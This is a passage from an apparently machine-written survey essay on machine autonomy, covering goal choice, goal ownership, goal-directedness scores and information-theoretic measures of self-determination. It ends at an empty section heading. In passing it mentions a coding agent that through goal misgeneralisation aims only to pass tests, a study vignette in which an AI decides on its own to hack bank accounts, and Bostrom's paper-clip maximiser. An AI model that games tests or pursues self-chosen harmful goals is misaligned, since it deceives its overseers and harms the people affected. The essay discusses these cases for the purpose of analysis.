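Few people doubt that a machine can pick subgoals, but they disagree about whether it can choose its final goal, the one it does not pursue for the sake of anything else. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on the long-term risks of AI have held that a rational agent would never change this goal. They argue that it would judge the change, like any other action, by how well it served the current goal, and that abandoning the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose makers told it to produce paper clips, and which goes on to turn the whole universe into them.

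The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that an artificial agent could choose its own final goal. He called this "full autonomy" and claimed only that it was possible in principle. He thinks an agent's beliefs affect both what its goal means to it and whether it accepts the goal as valid, whereas his opponents assume that an agent's beliefs about the world are entirely separate from what it ultimately wants.

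The argument about meaning starts from the fact that an agent has to interpret its goal in terms of what it knows. A machine with the goal of making paper clips would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one after the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have used the clip. If it decided that the wire didn't count, it would leave most of the universe alone. More precise wording doesn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone today who inherited a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, would have to give up the goal as impossible or guess what its author would have wanted.

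The argument about validity concerns machines with a general understanding of the world, including goals. Totschnig argues that such a machine would know that anyone has reason to pursue a goal only if it serves some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised.

The argument about meaning proves less than Totschnig wants. A builder who learns that the wiring he was told to install is dangerous may wire the house differently, but he is still trying to do what the client asked. If the argument about validity worked, it would establish real self-government. But defenders of fixed goals can reply that if the machine gives up paper clips because they serve nothing it values, then whatever it does value was its final goal all along. To answer them, Totschnig needs values themselves to be open to discovery or revision. He believes such a machine would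 change its goal under all four main theories of where values come from, but he concedes that philosophers have not settled which theory is right. His argument makes full autonomy a serious possibility, but it is hardly enough to predict that machines will become fully autonomous.

Totschnig exempted the systems of his day because each knew about only one domain, such as road traffic. That reason doesn't apply to agents built on language models, whose training text covers ethics and artificial intelligence among many other subjects. Their knowledge isn't too narrow for them to revise their final goals, but this doesn't show that they do.

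### What makes a goal one's own

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, agrees that understanding an artificial agent requires considering goals, but denies that the goals belong to the agent. A machine may set goals for itself, but these are subgoals that serve ends its designers chose. Popa's example is a program that monitors its user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises accordingly. An engineer could trace every step of the calculation without learning that the program errs in that direction because its designers wanted people to seek help.

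Popa still grants such a program "minimal agency", which requires only that a system be distinct from its environment and act by itself according to a goal or norm. Animals meet this condition through survival and reproduction, and machines through their designers' purposes. Popa mainly argues against Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who described artificial agents by their interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, without mentioning goals. If agents are described that way, nobody seems responsible whenever a learning machine does harm. Suppose a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Nobody programmed the collision, but people designed the robot to entertain children and failed to make it safe, so there is still somebody to hold responsible.

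Popa's account is persuasive about responsibility but less convincing about whose goal the machine is pursuing. Through goal misgeneralisation, for example, a coding agent may end up aiming only to pass tests, which is neither its designers' purpose nor a subgoal of it. Popa could correctly reply that the designers trained it badly, but that doesn't make the agent's goal theirs, just as bringing up a child badly doesn't make the child's ambitions the parents' own.

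Responsibility may not depend on who owns the goal. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that the law routinely holds people and companies responsible for acts of their agents that they neither foresaw nor wanted. Under American statutes on electronic contracts, a program can make a contract that no human reviews, and the decision to deploy the program counts as the necessary intent. Courts could therefore hold a company responsible for a machine whose goals were entirely its own.

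The comparison with children also raises a difficulty for the intentional account. Human goals have outside causes too, including genes, parents, schools and advertising. If an outside cause prevents a goal from being one's own, nobody is autonomous. Otherwise, a machine cannot be denied autonomy just because a designer shaped its goals.

One way out is to ignore where a desire came from and ask whether the agent now endorses it. This leads to a regress, because if a desire is the agent's own only when a higher-order desire endorses it, something must also make the higher-order desire the agent's own. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses. Structural theories, such as those of Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, end the regress by appealing to how the agent's attitudes fit together. Bratman, for instance, appeals to a person's lasting policies about which desires to treat as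 reasons. Procedural theories, such as those of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, consider how the agent came to have the desire or to endorse it. On these theories, an education that leaves people able to think critically is an acceptable cause, but hypnosis is not.

Both responses are awkward to apply to machines. A developer could build the structure by writing one program that sets goals, a second that reviews them and a third that reviews the second, but few people would think the third program made the system self-governing. A trained model's history is harder to fake, but it is also harder to judge because training can shape both the model's goals and the standards it would use to assess them. It is unclear whether this is more like education or hypnosis.

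Different theories of autonomy would apply different tests to a system told to choose its own goals. A structural theorist would ask whether the system endorses the goals it picks, and might not care that an operator ordered it to pick some. A procedural theorist would ask where it got the preferences it used to pick them. Luck and d'Inverno would ask only whether it has motivations.

### Detecting goals from outside

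Even people who agree on what makes a goal a system's own still need a way to detect such a goal. Daniel Dennett used prediction as the test. To take the *intentional stance* towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. If the predictions succeed, Dennett held, the system is an intentional system "whatever its innards".

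Courts reason similarly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case that Gervais and Nay discuss, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay argue that people dealing with current AI systems can hardly avoid the intentional stance, since predicting such systems from their mechanics is impractical. They also consider John Searle's objection that a computer has at most "derived" intentionality, inherited from its designers. They reply that the law has never required any other kind, and that a company's intent is also derived.

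The intentional stance helps an observer identify a system's goal, but not whether that goal is the system's own. By assuming that a chess program wants to win, an observer can predict its moves equally well whether the program chose to take up chess or a programmer built it only to play chess. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence that a machine has goals, but very poor evidence that it is autonomous in the intentional sense.

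Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, tried to go further than prediction. They distinguish an observer's judgement that something is autonomous, which may be mistaken, from the fact that it is. They propose "fortified ascription", in which knowledge of the mechanisms that generate the behaviour supports the judgement. They regard scientists as observers too, so they do not claim that science gives direct access to the fact. For example, someone who sees a toy car steer around the furniture may think it autonomous. Opening it and finding a receiver for a remote control would change their mind, while finding distance sensors wired to the steering would give them a better reason for that judgement.

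Opening up a language model means examining the numerical activity inside its network. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined this with observing the model's behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move towards a goal square in mazes presented as text. Its moves were further from optimal in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the look of particular mazes.

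Behaviour could also mislead. In one set of mazes, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it, so an observer might have concluded that it wanted the key. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, which recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. This supports the view that the model was heading for the goal square. It doesn't show that the goal was the model's own, and in this case it wasn't, because the prompt had assigned it.

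### Two attempts at a score

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test to help people decide how much oversight an AI system needs. The paper defines intentionality as a pattern of behaviour with five dimensions, based on the criteria that lawyers and philosophers use to infer intent.

| Dimension | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|
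| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective |
| Foresight | Anticipation of later consequences |
| Volition | Actions that the system starts without a prompt |
| Temporal commitment | Persistence over time and through interruptions |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit the end |

Evaluators score each dimension from 0 to 4 and take the average. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1, 2 and 3 start at averages of 1, 2 and 3. Level 4, the highest, starts at 3.6. To score a system, evaluators give it planning problems, multi-step jobs with tools, and stress tests that disrupt its work. Chiappetta and Mahari provide templates for these tasks, which evaluators have to adapt to each use.

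The test has no empirical results yet. Chiappetta and Mahari apply it only to an imaginary system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. They place this system at about 3.0, or level 3, but don't give the separate scores. They acknowledge that nobody has checked whether different raters would agree and that a system might simulate intentions during a test.

Volition comes closest to autonomy in the intentional sense, but the average score can hide a lack of it. A system with no volition and full marks on everything else would score 3.2 and reach level 3. Even a high volition score may mean only that the system selects its own subtasks, which is a choice of means. The test would therefore measure how persistently and coherently a system pursues a goal, regardless of who set it. This is useful for deciding on oversight, and Chiappetta and Mahari explicitly do not attribute autonomy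 to the systems they would score.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, expresses how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. A *utility function* U represents the goal by giving each outcome a value. The score for a system that behaves according to a policy π is:

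$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

D stands for each of the system's decisions, Pa_D for the information it bases that decision on, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. The set Π_U contains the candidate predictions. For each attainable level of success, it includes the most random policy that achieves exactly that level, which avoids building in any assumption about the system beyond how well it does. Because the set covers poor performance as well as good, a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing the goal. The formula takes the accuracy of the candidate that best predicts the system's real behaviour and subtracts the accuracy of pure chance.

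Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate also gives "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always goes away from it, because avoiding cheese so reliably isn't accidental either.

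MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without being blown off a cliff. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area and let the agent behave optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. If the goal is unknown, an investigator can search a class of utility functions for the best fit, but the result depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any system that never acts at random is maximally directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. The calculation also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large problems.

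In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse's movements may fit equally well with wanting this piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to end its hunger. Adding a second mouse that competes for the cheese makes each animal's best choice depend on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett might have accepted this without seeing it as a defect, since for him a good fit is what justifies talk of goals.

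A more basic limitation of MEG as a measure of autonomy is that a thermostat can score highly without having any part in choosing the temperature it maintains. If only the correct switch position has any value, a thermostat that never makes a mistake scores 0.69 for every reading, as much as the faultless mouse. The scores for separate decisions add up, so its total would be very large by the end of winter.

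### How people judge a machine that sets its own ends

If self-government requires choosing ends, people might treat a machine that chooses its own ends very differently from one that chooses only means. María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado tested something close to this in the five experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants from Britain and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after talking to a user, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the system and the user had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

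The second experiment had about 160 participants in three groups. In one version of the story, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank. In another, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and it decided by itself to hack. In the last, he only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and chose both the goal and the means.

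| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Within each group, the causal ratings of the AI and the user differed by a moderately large 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations. Participants' judgement of whether the AI or the user was the greater cause reversed when the AI could choose the means (weak autonomy, in Yamada's terms). Letting it choose the goal as well (strong autonomy) did not significantly change the causal ratings.

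This is a problem for the claim that the intentional account captures the ordinary idea of a responsible agent, but the evidence is limited. A study with groups of just over fifty could easily miss a small effect. The first two versions of the story also differed in what the user requested, which was a crime in one and something innocent in the other. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect who chose to break the law rather than how autonomous the AI was.

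These ratings shifted easily in the other experiments. In the original story, the AI that decided to hack the bank received a causal rating of 79.5. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the bank, participants gave the human about 92 and the AI less than 30. Adding a developer who had skipped the security tests lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

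The last experiment, with 80 people in each group, split the AI into two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. The user's rating was 50.9 when the story described the AI as a single system. In both versions, the user made the same request and the AI chose the means itself.

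## Autonomy as being driven from within: the mathematical measures

An investigator applying the intentional account has to find out which goals a system has and where they came from, while one applying the operational account has to decide which people count. Researchers in artificial life, who study living systems by imitating them in software, robots or chemistry, wanted a definition that would suit a bacterium as well as a robot, but a bacterium has no user and arguably no intentions. Some of them asked how far a system's own state determines what it does next, and found several ways to measure this self-determination numerically.

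### Behaving alone and making oneself

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, sorted the field's many definitions into two groups. *Behavioural autonomy* concerns how a system deals with its surroundings, for example by running without human intervention, reaching goals or coping with conditions that nobody planned for. A designer may have decided what the system is and what counts as success. *Constitutive autonomy* concerns whether the system produces and maintains its own identity. A robot vacuum cleaner may have plenty of behavioural autonomy, but it has no constitutive autonomy, because a factory made it and its cleaning does nothing to keep it in existence. (Rohde and Stewart's contrast between ascribed and genuine autonomy is different, since it concerns the observer's evidence.)

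The model for constitutive autonomy is *autopoiesis*, or self-production, an idea from the theoretical biology of the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, and these components keep regenerating the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough to keep reacting. Francisco Varela, who helped originate the idea, later extended autonomy to systems whose processes depend on each other in this circular way without physically making anything. He held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. Other theorists whom Froese and colleagues discuss allow for degrees, for instance according to how actively a system contributes to its own persistence.

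Froese and colleagues saw a drawback in each approach. Many machines meet the behavioural criteria almost trivially, while the constitutive criterion excludes nearly everything engineers build. The mathematical measures fall somewhere between the two. They quantify how much a system's inner state matters, but the investigator has to define the system's boundary in advance, whereas a cell produces its own boundary by growing a membrane.

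### Information shared between two moments

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in another paper called *Autonomy*, proposed what they described as a tentative measure. It relies on *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. If two people each toss a coin, seeing one result says nothing about the other, and the mutual information is zero. If the second person instead turns their coin to match the first, it is one bit. In symbols:

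$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. I(X;Y|Z) is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows Z.

Let S be the system's present state, S' its next state and E the present state of its environment. In the one-step form that Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, there are two measures of autonomy and one of dependence:

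$$A^*=I(S';S)\qquad A=I(S';S\mid E)\qquad nC=I(S';E\mid S)$$

A∗ measures how well the system's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the system's state improves the prediction for an observer who already knows the environment. The dependence term, nC (for "non-closure"), measures how much the environment improves it for an observer who already knows the system. When nC is zero, the system is *informationally closed*, meaning that an observer can predict any outside influence from the system's own state.

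A simple identity connects them. Suppose an observer learns both S and E and uses them to predict S'. The total information gained is the same whichever the observer learns first. Learning S first yields A∗, and adding E yields nC. Learning E first yields I(S';E), and adding S yields A. Therefore:

$$A^*+nC=A+I(S';E)$$

When the system and the environment would both have supplied the same information, A∗ credits it to the system and A does not.

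Bertschinger and colleagues' original version of A conditions on the environment's history as well as its present state. This matters for a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21 and leaves it as it is in between. At 20 degrees, an observer who knows only the current temperature can't predict whether the heating will be on a moment later, but one who also knows the thermostat's present state can, so the one-step A is above zero. An observer who has followed the temperature all day knows which threshold it crossed last, so the thermostat's state adds no information and A falls to zero. A simpler thermostat with a single threshold scores zero even in the one-step form. A device that people can leave alone for months may therefore have no self-determination by this measure.

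### Four systems that hold one bit

The measures are easiest to compare on systems small enough for a reader to calculate every value by hand. Each of these four systems has a state of 0 or 1, and the two states are equally likely at the start.

- A *latch* keeps its state whatever happens around it.
- A *copier in a random environment* takes on the result of a fresh coin toss at every step.
- A *copier in an unchanging environment* takes on a value that somebody picked at random at the beginning and never altered.
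- An *exclusive-or system* becomes 1 if its own state differs from a random input and 0 if they match.

| System | A∗ | A | nC | I(S';E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier, random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copier, unchanging environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or, random input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two autonomy measures agree about the latch, whose next state depends only on its present state. They also agree about the copier of coin tosses, whose present state is an old toss that doesn't help predict the next one.

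A and A∗ give opposite results for the other two systems. In an unchanging environment, the copier copies the same value each time, so its present state predicts its next state perfectly and A∗ is 1. But anyone who knows the environment gains nothing by also looking at the copier, so A is 0. The exclusive-or system's present state doesn't help predict its next state on its own, because the random input is as likely to flip it as to leave it unchanged, so A∗ is 0. But someone who knows the input needs only the present state to predict the next one perfectly, and can't predict it without that state, so A is 1.

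Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and A∗ when it fully controls it. By this rule, the copier in the unchanging environment scores 0, which seems right for something that only copies. Their recommendation does not cover cases like the exclusive-or system. There the system and its environment act *synergetically*, meaning that they jointly determine an outcome that neither predicts alone, and it is unclear why the outcome should be attributed to either one.

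### Why observation is not enough

The rule for choosing between A and A∗ only helps an investigator who already knows whether the system drives its environment or the reverse. Suppose a latch controls a lamp, which is its whole environment, and the lamp is on whenever the latch is at 1. The latch and lamp always agree and never change. A copier that follows an unchanging environment would produce the same record, so every number for the latch with the lamp would match the third row of the table, even though the latch controls its environment.

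For such cases Bertschinger and colleagues defined a causal version of their measure, which requires knowing how the system and environment interact. The investigator uses this knowledge to work out what would happen if someone set their states directly. Changing the lamp would not affect the latch, but changing the copier's environment would change the copier. If separate coin tosses set the states of the system and the environment, A becomes 1 for the latch and stays at 0 for the copier. Intervening does not settle the exclusive-or case, because the outcome still has no single cause.

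The same distinction applies to the coding agent that needs a programmer's approval. If the programmer says yes to every command for a month, and an investigator treats those answers as the agent's environment, nC is zero because answers that never vary carry no information. It would also be zero with approvals switched off. Yet the agent would stop if the programmer refused a command. A causal score could include this power to refuse, which a score based only on the month's records would miss.

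### Predicting a system from its own past

Anil Seth developed a measure of autonomy that works directly on time series such as speeds, positions or temperatures. *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) bases it on *Granger causality*, the idea that one variable causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future. To measure a system's influence on itself, an investigator predicts the system's future from the past of external variables, then adds the system's own past. The resulting improvement in prediction is the system's *G-autonomy*. Seth's fuller account, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), reports that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predation.

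G-autonomy closely resembles A, since both measure how much a system's past helps predict its future once its environment is known. Their mathematics is also related. Barnett, Barrett and Seth's *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* connects Granger causality with transfer entropy, the information measure behind nC. Seth's G-autonomy is easier to calculate because it uses regression and doesn't require a list of every possible state, but a linear regression can miss a relationship entirely. In the exclusive-or system, neither the system's past nor the input would improve the regression's predictions, so G-autonomy would be zero although A is 1.

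The result also depends on what the investigator records and how often. Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, give the example of a driverless car. From one second to the next, the car's speed can be predicted well from its own recent speed, and knowing that the passenger is on the phone doesn't help. Over an afternoon, the addresses the passenger enters predict very well where the car will be. The car therefore seems autonomous on the shorter time scale and obedient on the longer one. Both results are sound, since the car controls its speed and the passenger chooses the destination. But an investigator who published only the short-term result could make almost any machine look self-determined.

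### Tracing a single action

A, A∗ and G-autonomy are averages over many steps, so they cannot show whether a particular action came from within. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) addressed that question in *When is an action caused from within?*, using simulated agents in which they could inspect every internal connection.

Each agent had a network of at most eight binary units (two sensors, two motors and four hidden units). It moved left or right along the bottom of a small grid, catching some falling blocks and avoiding others depending on their width. In the baseline task, agents with two sensors had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid those of width 3. A second group did the same task with only one sensor. A third group kept both sensors but had to catch blocks of widths 1 and 4 and avoid those of widths 2 and 3. Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations for each condition over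 30,000 generations.

Juel and colleagues then asked which units, in which states, had caused each action, using a method that compares what happened with what would have happened had the units been in other states. In one example, an agent moved right because one motor was off and the other on. One sensor and one hidden unit had caused the first motor to be off, while the same sensor and two other hidden units had caused the second to be on. The agent's other sensor was directly connected to both motors but played no part in that move. They then traced the causes of those causes up to 15 steps back, stopping early if they reached only sensors. The larger the hidden units' share of the total causal strength, the more the action came from within.

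Agents with one sensor had a larger hidden share than the baseline agents, both immediately before an action and over the whole chain. They seem to have made up for the missing sensor by relying on memory. This finding covers only the 11 one-sensor populations that passed 80% success, whereas almost all populations in the other two conditions passed it. Agents on the harder sorting task had longer chains than the baseline agents but no larger hidden share, because their sensors and hidden units both contributed more. A difficult task can therefore make an agent's inner workings more elaborate without making its actions more internally driven.

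Causal tracing is the most detailed of these methods and can distinguish identical movements that had different causes. But it assumes that the cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. Philosophers disagree about this, and Juel and colleagues leave the question open.

### Influence on the world

*Empowerment* also comes from information theory, and people can easily mistake it for a measure of autonomy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* as the information capacity of an agent's "actuation channel", which is the most information the agent could send through its actions into what its own sensors later detect. An agent with a switch that reliably controls one visible lamp has one bit of empowerment, and an agent that can reliably produce any of four distinguishable results has two bits. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so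 leaving the switch alone doesn't reduce the score.

An isolated latch has one bit of autonomy by either A or A∗ but no empowerment, because it affects nothing. A remote-controlled crane with a camera has high empowerment, even though an operator decides its every movement. Empowerment is therefore closer to agency, the capacity to act on the world, than to self-determination. The two can still interact, because an agent with enough control over its surroundings can keep them predictable and so receive less information from outside that its own state didn't already contain.

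### Agents that behave alike

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many of the proposed measures on the same agents to find out whether the measures reflected what an agent did or how its network did it. This required agents that were equally successful but wired differently, so she evolved them.

The agents had to follow a path across a grid, turning left or right when they met certain symbols. In the first and simplest condition, two symbols had fixed meanings. In the second, their meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent could do well by working out the current meanings and remembering them. The third had four symbols with changing meanings. Albantakis ran 50 evolutions for each condition and took one agent from the end of each. She analysed the 97 agents that completed every path, made up of 50 from the first condition,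 31 from the second and 16 from the third. The agents had at most four hidden units. The successful ones used about two on average in the first condition and more than three in the others.

Albantakis calculated A from the agents' recorded activity, conditioning on the previous four sets of sensor readings instead of the environment. These agents were deterministic, so A was the uncertainty that remained about an agent's state given those readings. A was about 0 bits in the first condition and about 1 bit in the other two. In the second condition, the extra bit was probably the agent's memory of what the symbols meant in that trial. Within each condition, A barely varied between agents, even though they had evolved different wiring.

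She then calculated a causal version from what the network would do in any possible state, including states it never reached while following a path. This score varied widely among agents in the same condition, although it correlated with the observed version at 0.70. The share of each action that came directly from hidden units also varied widely, and it did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy.

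So two agents that complete the same paths can differ greatly in self-determination, and an investigator may have to examine their internal mechanisms to tell. Albantakis considers this a reason to prefer causal measures, because autonomy should depend on a system's mechanisms. That dependence makes the measures inconvenient for a supervisor, who may not care which of two equally reliable agents has more loops in its network. Her results also count against treating "driven from within" as a single quantity, since an agent can have rich internal dynamics that contribute little to a particular action.

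### Agents that learn

Albantakis's agents evolved over generations, and their networks stayed fixed during their lives. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It uses *partial information decomposition*, which splits the information that S and E together give about S' into four parts: information unique to the system, information unique to the environment, shared information (which either source would supply), and synergistic information (which takes both).

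Each of the four one-bit systems has just one of these parts. The latch's bit is unique to the system, and the coin copier's is unique to its environment. The copier in an unchanging environment has a shared bit, and the exclusive-or system has a synergistic one. The two autonomy measures combine the parts differently:

$$A^*=\text{unique to }S+\text{shared}\qquad A=\text{unique to }S+\text{synergistic}$$

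In Ingel and colleagues' first experiment, an agent collected food from the corners of a five-by-five grid. It earned 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for every move, and the food had either a 4% or a 10% chance of disappearing at each step. The researchers defined the agent's internal state as the set of corners it was heading for. During training, the shared part rose because the agent's destination increasingly matched the position of the food. As the agent approached the best strategy, its surroundings explained more of its behaviour and its autonomy scores fell. When the chance of food disappearing was 4%, the best strategy was always to go after it, and the part unique to the agent ended at zero.

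In the second experiment, the agent had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1, but sometimes it could not see the current symbol, which gave it a reason to rely on itself. Ingel and colleagues varied the probability of hiding a symbol from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained 30 networks with memory at each setting. To calculate the measures, they had to sort the contents of the memory into just 15 categories.

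A accounted for only a small part of the information about the agent's next state when at least half of the symbols were visible, but for most of it when more than half were hidden. The raw value of A fell as more symbols were hidden, but its share rose because the total information fell faster. The same data could therefore support opposite conclusions depending on whether A was reported in bits or as a proportion.

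Ingel and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted how well agents handled changes to the symbols. In one test, they altered one in five of the visible symbols at random. The part unique to the agent correlated with success under this noise, and the correlation was stronger for agents that had learned with hidden symbols more often. That makes sense, since an agent that relies on memory is less easily misled by a false reading. In another test, they changed the sequence from 2, 1, 1 to 2, 2, 2 and found no interesting relationship with the scores. Most agents copied the new sequence while they could see it and returned to the old one when they couldn't.

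Ingel and colleagues suggest that the unique part may be a better measure of autonomy than A because it avoids the question of who should get credit for synergy, but they leave the matter open. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the decomposition, though the two methods that Ingel and colleagues tried gave similar patterns here.

### The latch objection

An isolated latch gets the maximum score for a one-bit system, which looks absurd if autonomy is supposed to be an achievement. Bown and Martin raise a similar problem with a tape player. A musician who plays along has no effect on it, and someone who has heard the tape often enough can predict perfectly what it will play from what it has already played.

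Requiring an autonomous system to be somewhat unpredictable might not rule out a tape player, because a long enough tape might be harder to predict than a simple improvising program. Bown and Martin report that Bertschinger and colleagues also required an adaptive system to be able to pursue different objectives in the same environment, which brings goals back into the definition. The investigator could instead record other variables. If these include which tape is playing, how loud it is and whether the machine is on, the operator's actions predict everything the tape player does, and it no longer seems autonomous. This works only because the investigator already knew which answer to look for.

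Accepting the latch's score is simpler, as with the payroll program's high score for working unattended. The latch is independent of its surroundings but can't do anything with that independence. Its score of one bit comes from comparing many latches, half of them set to 1. A single latch that never changes carries no uncertainty, so it scores zero.

Memory is a harder problem. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary also called *Autonomy*, reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems, but memories usually come from outside. Albantakis points out that the bit she found in her agents might disappear if she took more of their past inputs into account. With a long enough history, A might capture only random noise inside the system, which few people would call autonomy. If the history is short, a system scores as autonomous for merely repeating recent inputs. Albantakis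 thinks memory should count for something, because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. This is a sensible compromise, since people also learned most of what they know from others. But the score then depends on how long a history the researcher chooses, and the mathematics doesn't determine that length.

### Where the system ends

Each of these measures requires a boundary between the system and its environment, and moving the boundary can change the result. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither A nor A∗ can fall when an investigator counts more of the environment as part of the system. For example, the copier of coin tosses scores zero alone. Counting the coin as part of the system raises the score to one bit without any change to the copier, because the present toss determines the copier's next state.

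The same applies to the coding agent and its programmer. Measuring the agent alone counts each approval as an outside influence. Measuring the two together counts approvals as internal events, and the pair can't score lower than the agent did alone. The combined measurement is reasonable if the question is how independently the pair works, but it is useless for judging how independent the agent is of the programmer.

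Krakauer and colleagues turned the problem into a method for finding individuals in biological data. They propose adding variables to a candidate system until adding more no longer improves predictions of its future. Juel and colleagues suggest looking for causal borders that a system maintains itself, which would bring the measures closer to constitutive autonomy. Both proposals could help with organisms, which tend to hold together, but software often has no natural boundary.

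Even when a pattern is well defined, the states chosen to describe it may not cover everything that can happen to it. Bertschinger and colleagues applied their measure to gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, and in open space its own state predicts its future well. But as Bown and Martin note, most collisions destroy the glider, and a measure defined on the glider's states has no state for its absence.

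### Agents built on language models

Juel and colleagues could work through all the states of their agents because each agent had eight binary units and so only 256 possible states. A language-model agent's state includes at least the text it is working with. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, the number of possible texts 100 fragments long has 470 digits. That is too many to list, let alone to estimate how often each one follows another.

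Collecting more records would not help much. Suppose an investigator logs 1,000 steps of a coding agent's work, and neither the agent's state nor its environment ever repeats exactly. A simple count of what followed what would give an A∗ of about 10 bits, because each state would appear to predict the next perfectly. The same count would give an A of zero, because the environment would appear to predict everything too. Both values would be artifacts of having too little data.

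The boundary between the agent and its environment is also unusually hard to draw. Usually, the trained network does not change between calls, and the program around it supplies the earlier conversation again as text. If the system is the network alone, that text belongs to the environment, and the agent has almost no state of its own to carry forward. Including the text in the system gives the agent a great deal of state, but much of it consists of instructions from people and results from tools.

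An investigator could use much coarser descriptions. The agent's state might be "reading", "editing", "testing" or "waiting", and the environment's state might be whether the agent's principal has sent a message in the last minute. The calculation would then be easy, and it could show whether messages changed what the agent did. But it would not detect a message that made the agent switch from editing one file to editing another, so its usefulness would depend heavily on the categories.

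It is unclear whether anyone has applied these measures to a current language-model agent. Juel, Albantakis, Ingel and their colleagues experimented with far smaller systems. More recently, *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) proposed new information measures of self-determination and illustrated them with a toy experiment in the Game of Life.

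## Whether autonomy can be separated from goals

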